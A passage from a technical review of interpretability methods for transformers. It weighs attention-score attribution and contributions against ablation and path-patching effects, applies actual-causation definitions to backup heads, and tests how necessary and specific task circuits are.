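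**Splitting queries and keys.** The CD-T method of Hsu and colleagues lets the attention weights vary, but it assigns terms that combine one component's query with another's key to the remainder. G wrote only into the query, so it gets nothing. V had no part in the match, so it gets half of 5, its share under evenly spread attention. The method can recover a match when one component supplied both the query and the key, as when an early head marks the identity of every token for a later head to compare.

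When an S-inhibition head's output at the last position steers attention towards "Mary", that effect also ends up in the remainder. CD-T can still credit the head through other routes, for instance if a name mover copies something from the last position. Hsu and colleagues note that their algorithm doesn't distinguish direct from indirect effects, so the final score doesn't show which route produced it.

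**Attributing the match score.** Kamath and colleagues instead decompose the score itself. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and direction $f_i$. Multiplying out the query and the key gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{query position}} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{key position}} a_i\, a_j\, f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j + \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

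where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of features, one on each side. They also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, part of the score came from features for the names of aunts and uncles on the "Sally" token. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed those features only where selected heads compute their match scores, leaving the content that the heads copy unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They attribute the difference to later heads compensating, as in the Hydra effect.

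A second example is even closer to the numerical gate. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Broadly similar features on the "banana" token fed into both answers, so a graph with frozen attention does little to explain why they differ. The difference was in which heads carried those features. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. On the "yellow" prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads, which changed the answer to "No".

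This approach identifies which features made a position match, but the match score isn't the attention weight. If a component adds 3 to the score of every position, the softmax returns the same weights, so a large contribution can have no effect. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at competing positions, but can't automatically find the ones that matter. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by working with the weights after the softmax. It looks for a small set of upstream outputs whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given position.

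Explaining an attention pattern also tends to raise the question of where its features came from. On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues traced the heads' attention to "correct answer" features on the correct option. They couldn't fully trace how the model computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

### Cutting the same path

In the numerical example, freezing the attention while replacing G would leave the output at 4, so G's effect would be 0, the same as its contribution. The two numbers differed because the ordinary replacement changed the output through the query, a path that the contribution leaves out. This suggests that a contribution predicts an effect best when the intervention cuts the path that the contribution describes. For direct logit attribution under zero ablation, the two are equal when everything else stays at its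 clean value.

Heimersheim and Nanda compare two ways component A can affect the output C. In the first, A acts only through component B. In the second, A acts on C directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or dampens A's signal. Ordinary patching replaces whole components, so it gives the same results in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by changing only what A sends directly to C.

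Chen and colleagues tested how well contributions predict path-specific effects in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they calculated two scores over 1,000 sentences:

- The attention score measures how unevenly the component's output changes a later head's match scores across positions. It holds the query fixed, considers only the keys, and takes the standard deviation. Adding 2 to the scores of three positions gives 0, while adding 0, 0 and 3 gives about 1.4.
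- The MLP score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the pre-activations of a later MLP layer.

They summed each score over all later heads or MLP layers. Then they subtracted the component's output from the input to the later attention layers but not the MLP layers, or vice versa. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text.

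Within each source layer, the attention scores had average rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.86 with the damage from cutting the route to attention. The MLP scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.96 with the damage from cutting the route to MLP layers. Comparing components within one layer matters because they all have the same later layers to influence, whereas scores compared across layers could correlate well with damage just because they are higher for components with more layers after them.

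The lower correlations for attention fit the idea that the score and the cut should cover the same paths. The attention score covers only keys, but the cut also removes the component from the queries and values. The correlations may also be lower because, as Chen and colleagues suggest, disturbing attention patterns affects the output less directly than disturbing MLP activations.

The experiment isn't a clean test of the idea, though. A component that writes a longer vector tends to score higher and do more damage when removed, whichever route we cut. Chen and colleagues also chose five components per layer spread across the range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than components with similar scores. A sharper test would compare the same scores with the damage from cutting the wrong route and from an ordinary ablation.

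Their results on IOI come closer to such a comparison. They excluded layer 0 and ranked the remaining heads that feed the name movers by credit. When they counted only credit through queries, the route that Wang and colleagues had patched, S-inhibition heads had a median rank of 1 and appeared in every case. Through keys, the median rank was 10 and the heads appeared in 48% of cases. With queries, keys and values combined, the median rank was 4. The S-inhibition heads stood out most clearly when credit was measured along the route that had been patched.

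Agreement was weaker on the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had used patching to find that MLP layer 8 relies on a group of six heads. The highest-ranked of the six was second among the contributors to that layer, again excluding layer 0, but another was only 31st. So matching the path doesn't guarantee that a large contribution means a large effect.

### Why effects don't multiply along a path

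If A supplied 40% of B, and B supplied all of C, removing A doesn't necessarily reduce C by 40%, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Mueller illustrates this with another of Ned Hall's examples. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the hiker would also have survived without the boulder, so survival doesn't depend on it.

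The boulder affects safety both directly and through ducking. Let safety be 1 − boulder + ducking, and let ducking equal boulder. The direct effect is −1, the effect through ducking is +1, and the total effect is 0. In a linear network, the total effect is the sum of the effects along all routes, but the effect along one route alone may be misleading.

Adding up the routes isn't enough to find a component's effect when a step is nonlinear. Suppose A affects C only through B. B receives 2 from A and 3 from elsewhere, and C is 1 when B exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. Replacing B with zero lowers C from 1 to 0, but replacing A with zero only lowers B from 5 to 3, so C stays at 1. Multiplying A's share of B (2/5) by B's share of C (1) gives A 0.4 of C, although A's effect on C is 0.

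Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together rule out these failures. The first is that every path from A to C passes through B, which excludes the boulder case. The second is that A can bring about every value B can take, which excludes the threshold case. Mueller thinks either condition is unlikely to hold for single neurons, heads or features, because each of these components usually has many inputs and many paths lead around it. The residual stream as a whole could be a bottleneck that every path passes through, but it is hard to interpret.

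If researchers include in a circuit only the components that noticeably change the output, they may leave out the ones that explain how an important intermediate result arises. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a very small language model that continues numbered lists correctly. Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a set of features, including one in layer 3's attention output that promotes the next item in a sequence. Their circuit had no edges leading into that feature, so it didn't show what caused the feature to activate.

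Mueller reran the search with the layer 3 feature's activation as the target instead of the difference between two logits. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in layer 0, features for sequences of numbers in layer 1, and features for increasing sequences in layer 2. A parallel chain started with commas and led to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. The circuit suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers, and less to other kinds of sequence.

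Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a similar change of target for IOI. A researcher can find the components that control the gate by measuring how strongly a name mover attends to "Mary" instead of measuring the logit difference. In both cases the researcher still measures an effect, but on an intermediate value. A component that affects this value may have no effect on the answer, for the same reason that the boulder had no effect on the hiker's survival.

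Including every such local dependency would make the circuit too large to understand. Mueller's search also found features that are active inside citations containing a number, possibly only because his text sample contains many citations. He recommends searching with more varied text and testing the resulting circuit on data that differs from that text in controlled ways. He calls the succession circuit an anecdote, and he labelled its features by hand, so it illustrates what searches based on output effects can miss but not how often.

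## Which measure supports which claim about mechanism

A component can cause an important intermediate result without affecting the answer. Whether it is part of "the mechanism" then depends on what a researcher means by the phrase, which can stand for at least five claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim about a component | Measurement it needs | Measurement that can mislead | Case that defeats the misleading one |
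|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote this part of the answer on this input | Contribution to the logit difference in the clean run | Total effect | A name mover writes much of the answer, but backups fill in when we ablate it |
| The answer would fail without it | Total effect, with a stated replacement | Contribution | An S-inhibition head contributes little, but the name movers depend on it |
| It is enough when the rest is at reference values | Change in the output when we restore it in a run on an altered prompt | Total effect of removing it | One input of an AND circuit is indispensable but achieves nothing alone |
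| It carries certain information to a particular later component | Change in the later component when we patch only the route between the two, using a prompt that differs in that information | Contribution to the later component's input | A head writes the same large vector on every prompt |
| Removing it will change the model's behaviour in use | Total effect of the planned removal on the kind of text the model will process | Total effect on the prompts of one task | Removing head 10.7 helps on IOI sentences but raises the loss on ordinary text |

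*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, covers two of these claims. It calls a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when we remove it, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. The survey's test for sufficiency is weaker than its definition. The test restores the component's clean output in a run on a prompt that lacks the relevant information, but the other components are also active in that run. For example, an IOI sentence with the names' roles swapped still leads the model to predict a name, so a head that restores "Mary" in that run is sufficient only together with everything the two sentences have in common.

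*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses "sufficient" in another sense, to mean that patching a set of components shifts the model's output on average over many inputs. The paper warns that researchers often go on to call the set *the* mechanism, which also implies that the output depends on the set and that no other set would do. An average shift doesn't establish either claim. Whether the answer depended on the set for a particular input is a counterfactual question, and the paper notes that answering it requires saying what stays fixed. Total and direct effects hold different things fixed, so "the answer depends on this head" can be true for one but not the other.

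Claims about information also require evidence that the network uses what a component carries. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a simple classifier that could identify whose pieces were on which squares from the network's activations, which showed that the activations contained this information. They then added a vector that changed one square from "yours" to "mine", and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is evidence that the network uses the information. But they added the vector to the residual stream at every layer, so the result doesn't identify which later components read it. To support a claim about one particular component, researchers would need to change only what that component receives.

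### The argument for contribution

The case for treating contributions as the proper description of a mechanism has four steps:

1. An explanation of how the model produced an answer describes the computation that ran on that input.
2. An ablated run is a different computation, because later components receive different inputs and respond to them.
3. An effect is a difference between the two runs, so it depends partly on how the model responds to the ablation.
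4. An effect therefore describes more than the computation that ran, whereas a contribution comes from that run alone.

Ferrando and Voita build their graph of information flow routes from a single run, so they don't need to choose a contrasting prompt. Patching does require that choice, and they blamed it for patching's fragile results on the greater-than task.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon's theory of causation fits this view. It holds that a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, as when one billiard ball passes momentum to another. Whether this happened doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Mueller finds the theory appealing but asks what the conserved quantity would be in a transformer. The logit is a possible candidate, since relevance methods pass a roughly constant total back through the layers, but that total stays constant only because researchers chose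 rules that keep it so. Mueller sees a similar idea in Ferrando and Voita's work, but objects that they measure importance by similarity to a sum, which doesn't guarantee that the resulting graph is causally accurate.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* gives a more practical reason to prefer contributions. In its main task, a language model sees solved arithmetic problems with the operator hidden, such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and "3 ? 5 = 8", and has to solve a new one. The researchers changed one example to follow a different operator. Across this task and a similar one with invented words, this lowered the accuracy of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models by an average of 16 percentage points, even though the good examples always outnumbered the bad one. When the bad example made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed that example's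 operator 81% of the time.

The researchers wanted to find the late heads that fail to resolve this conflict. Patching an early head could have removed the conflict altogether, so they used contributions instead of patching. They scored each head by how much its contribution to the correct operator's logit minus the wrong operator's logit fell when they introduced the bad example.

This is a good reason to avoid total effects, but it doesn't count against interventions in general. Write $c_k$ for head $k$'s contribution when all the examples agree and $c'_k$ for its contribution when one is bad. The head's score is

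$$\text{score}_k = c_k - c'_k .$$

If we replace only head $k$'s output in the run with the bad example with its output from the run without that example, and hold every other component and the final divisor fixed, the logit difference rises by $c_k - c'_k$ (apart from any difference between the two runs' divisors). The score is therefore also the direct effect of a patch. Holding the other heads fixed keeps the conflict in place, which the researchers needed.

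The score can't distinguish a head that handles the conflict badly from one that accurately passes on a bad signal from earlier layers. Ablating a group of early heads lowered the scores of several high-scoring late heads, so some of the signal comes from earlier layers.

The paper acknowledges that these contributions don't guarantee causal influence, so the researchers also tested the heads by ablation. Masking the five highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-0.6B improved accuracy under conflict by a relative 10.3%. In Qwen3-4B, masking the top five, eight or ten heads improved it by less than 2%. Masking random heads made every model slightly worse. The contributions therefore identified heads whose removal helps, but they poorly predicted how much it helps.

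### The argument for effect

Those who favour interventions start from a different idea of what a mechanism is:

1. A claim about a mechanism states what depends on what.
2. A component can contribute to a value even though the answer doesn't depend on the component, because a later component erases the contribution or no later component reads it.
3. To find out whether the answer depends on the component, we have to change the component and observe what happens.
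4. Contributions can therefore suggest a mechanism, but only an intervention can test it.

Mueller uses "mechanism" as the literature on causality does, to mean the causal chain from a cause to its effect. He starts from David Lewis's account of causal dependence, in which E depends on C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Of the alternatives he considers, theories that define causes by regular succession end up treating correlation as causation, and theories based on short descriptions can pick out variables that describe an effect without producing it. He adds that philosophers proposed many of the alternatives because counterfactuals are usually hard to observe, a reason that doesn't apply to neural networks.

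The argument that contributions are merely correlational because they can be erased or go unread is too strong when the value is a logit. The unembedding reads everything that components write at the last position, so no contribution to a logit goes unread. Under zero ablation, the contribution is also the component's direct effect, even if a later component erases its output. The argument shows only that a component's total effect can't be inferred from its contribution.

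The argument for contribution also depends on a weak assumption, that describing one run is enough to explain it. For example, one head might copy whichever name it attends to, while another writes "Mary" on every prompt. On a sentence where the answer is "Mary", both heads can write the same vector and so have the same contribution. Most researchers would say they work differently, but the difference appears only on other inputs or under intervention. Contributions show what each component supplied in a run, but we need other runs to find out what function it computed.

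### Artificial states, units and reference values

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the model in states that never occur naturally. Mueller repeats an example from Nanda, in which the joint activations of two neurons are spread evenly around a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred on zero, the average activation is $(0, 0)$, at distance 1 from every state the pair takes, so mean ablation creates a state that the model never produces. Replacing the pair's activations with those from another prompt keeps them on the circle, although their combination with the other components' activations may still be new.

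Mueller accepts that such replacements are not fully principled but thinks they can still establish causal dependence. If replacing the pair's value changes the output, the output depends on that value. But the change may come from misleading information that the replacement inserted, as in Li and Janson's account of spoofing, so it doesn't show that the model needed the information the pair carried. This objection doesn't apply to claims about how a model will behave in use after a component is removed, because a developer who deletes a head will run the model in exactly this artificial state.

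Both measures depend on how we divide the network into components. McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that layers are probably too coarse, but ablated whole layers because researchers had not established how to group neurons into meaningful units. This matters less for contributions to a logit, because an attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. When heads are redundant, their individual effects don't add up to the layer's effect, so measuring heads one at a time can give the wrong impression of the layer.

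Measuring a head's effect also requires a reference value to replace its output, whereas measuring its contribution to a logit does not. The claim being tested sometimes determines that value. If a developer plans to delete a head, the reference is whatever the deletion leaves in its place. If the claim is that a head carries a certain piece of information, the reference is the head's output on a prompt in which that information differs. The choice is most open for the general claim that an answer would fail without the head, so it helps to report results for several reference values. A result that holds for only one of them may depend more on the replacement than on the head.

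### Actual causation

McGrath and colleagues ask whether, when a model repairs itself, the component responsible for an answer is the attention layer that supports it in the intact model or the components that compensate once that layer is ablated. They suggest that theories of *actual causation*, which concern what caused a particular event, might help, and cite Joseph Halpern's 2016 book on the subject.

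Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of *preemption*. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, but her throw is clearly what shattered it.

Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a well-known definition of an actual cause, which Halpern modified in 2015. In simple terms, a set of components caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

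1. The components had the values in question, and the outcome occurred.
2. We can prevent the outcome by changing the components in the set while holding some others, or none, at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the previous condition.

*Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) points out that if we hold nothing fixed, the middle condition is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have occurred without the cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) explains that the modified version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Other versions also allow values that the variables didn't have.

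Suppose we add a gate to the case of a head and its backup. A name mover N writes 2 when the gate, an earlier head G, directs N's attention to the right name, and 0 otherwise. A backup B writes whatever N leaves missing, which is 2 − N. The logit difference is N + B, and the outcome to explain is that this difference exceeds 1.

| Change | Held at its clean value | N | B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
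| None | – | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove N | nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove N | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove G | nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove G | N and B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove G | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing N alone leaves the logit difference unchanged, because B makes up for it. If we hold B at its clean output of 0 and then remove N, the logit difference falls to 0, so N is an actual cause. This test measures N's direct effect, since nothing else in the example comes between N and the output. Gong and colleagues ran a similar test on the real name movers, holding the backups at their clean outputs, and found a larger effect.

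G is also an actual cause under this definition, although its total and direct effects are both 0. The total effect is 0 because the backup, B, compensates, and the direct effect is 0 because G acts only through the name mover, N. To find G's role, we have to hold B fixed and let N respond. Removing G then lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0.

Redundant components that are active at the same time give a different result. In the $\min(1, a+b)$ example with both inputs at 1, removing either input while holding the other at its actual value leaves the output at 1. Only removing both changes the output, so the pair is the cause. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* calls each member of such a pair part of a cause and, following Halpern, also calls it a "cause". Unlike ordinary ablations of the two components, the definition can separate redundancy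 from backup behaviour because it uses the values from the clean run.

Holding a component at its clean value can also give an odd result when that component is an eraser. Suppose A writes 3, an eraser removes 2.7 of it, and the other components contribute 2, for a logit difference of 2.3. If we remove A and let the eraser respond, it has nothing to remove and the difference is 2. If we remove A but hold the eraser at −2.7, the difference is −0.7. Under the definition, A then counts as a cause of the difference exceeding 1, although the difference would still exceed 1 without A if the eraser could respond.

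### What the definition leaves open for graded values

The definition is about whether something happened, so applying it to a logit difference requires a threshold. In the earlier example, three heads each contribute 1.5 to a logit difference of 3.5. Removing one head leaves 2.0, removing two leaves 0.5, and removing all three leaves −1.0.

| Outcome to explain | Smallest set whose removal prevents it |
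|---|---|
| The difference is above 3 | any one head |
| The difference is above 1 | any two heads |
| The difference is above 0 | all three heads |

The network and the run are the same in every row. The definition gives a clear answer for each threshold, but it doesn't help us choose one. "The right name is ahead" is a natural choice for studying the model's top answer, but each head is then only part of a cause, even though each has a total effect of 1.5.

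We also have to decide which alternative values a component could take, which is the same problem as choosing a reference value. In the example with the gate, the backup writes 0 in the clean run. If its only alternative is to write 2, changing it can't bring the logit difference below 1, so it isn't a cause. If it could also write −2, that change would prevent the outcome, and the definition would count the backup as a cause even though it was inactive.

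The definition doesn't measure how much each cause matters, either. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) describes a grade for causes called the degree of responsibility, which depends on how much else we have to change before the outcome depends on the cause. In the usual version, a cause gets $1/(k+1)$ if we first have to change $k$ other variables. If ten heads each suffice for a result, we have to remove nine before the result depends on the tenth, so each gets 1/10, the same as its Shapley value. But the grade doesn't measure how much a component writes. Suppose three heads contribute 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, and the outcome is that their sum exceeds 1. Removing any one of them prevents the outcome, so all three get the highest grade of 1.

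*What caused what?* (2017) develops a quantitative theory of actual causation and suggests using it to find out why a neural network misclassified an image. The theory is for discrete systems, but a transformer's activations are continuous. For now, a researcher who wants to keep effect sizes can use part of Halpern's idea without a threshold, by reporting how far the logit difference falls and which components the experiment held at their clean values.

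### Overdetermination in other sciences

Yetman defends interventions on language models against the objection that effects can be overdetermined, as when a house burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. He replies that every science that learns about causes by intervening has to deal with overlapping and overdetermined causes. Neuroscientists, for example, debate how to interpret the results of stimulating part of the brain with magnetic pulses. Rejecting interventions on language models because of overdetermination would mean rejecting much of science too.

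He adds that researchers who study networks are better placed than most because they can repeat an event with one cause removed. If the house still burns down when they remove only the grease fire, and again when they remove only the lightning, then each cause was sufficient on its own. This finding is part of the explanation rather than an obstacle to it.

The comparison with other sciences counters the claim that interventions can't, in principle, reveal mechanisms. But the two experiments in the time-machine example are not enough. The house would also burn down both times if an arsonist had set it alight and neither the grease nor the lightning mattered. To rule this out, we need a third run with both suspected causes removed.

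### Are circuits necessary, specific and stable?

Removing a set of components may damage performance on a task because the model needs them for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions. It scored components with two methods, RelP and the gradient-based EAP-IG. A task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. One set of circuits used attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another used individual MLP neurons.

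They measured necessity by comparing a circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}} .$$

The comparison matters because removing a tenth of a model is likely to do some damage whichever parts we choose. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary for five of the six tasks. The exception was a Boolean logic task, even though its circuit was consistent across examples. So finding the same components on every example doesn't show that the task depends on them.

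To measure specificity, the researchers compared the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| | EAP-IG, heads and MLP blocks | RelP, heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
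| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were stable across examples but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, except on IOI, where removing the task's neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

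If removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's circuit both reduce accuracy to about chance, a small gap between their effects is hard to interpret, because accuracy can't fall much further. A second experiment partly addresses this by splitting each pair of circuits into shared and unshared components. Removing the shared components reduced accuracy the most on every task except addition. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of whole heads and MLP blocks can be fairly specific. For the other tasks, removing the unshared components of a task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself.

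In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks, and 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three heads attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, giving it 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. Finding these components in a circuit for addition reveals little about how the model adds, even if they are indispensable. A component's effect on a task supports a claim about that task only if it is larger than the component's effect on other tasks.

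Instability across examples is also less informative than it appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different compute different things. In their task, a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control set with tokens sampled by their frequency. For each of the five sets, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models by removing unneeded connections, which gave 75 circuits.

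The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only in one band's circuit also helped with tokens from the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same band also produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, arguing that the model has several equivalent routes and that small differences in the inputs determine which of them the search keeps.

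To check whether the tests could detect a real difference, they were run on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected differences in both the circuits' connections and what the circuits did. This makes the negative result for the Pythia models more convincing.

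The low recurrence of neurons in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* could similarly arise because interchangeable neurons rank highly on different examples. Testing this would require checking whether the neurons selected on one example also support the right answer on others. Makou and colleagues tested models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, mainly on copying, with a smaller replication on grammatical agreement. They compared connections between whole components, so the models could still process rare and common tokens through separate features inside the same heads and MLP blocks.
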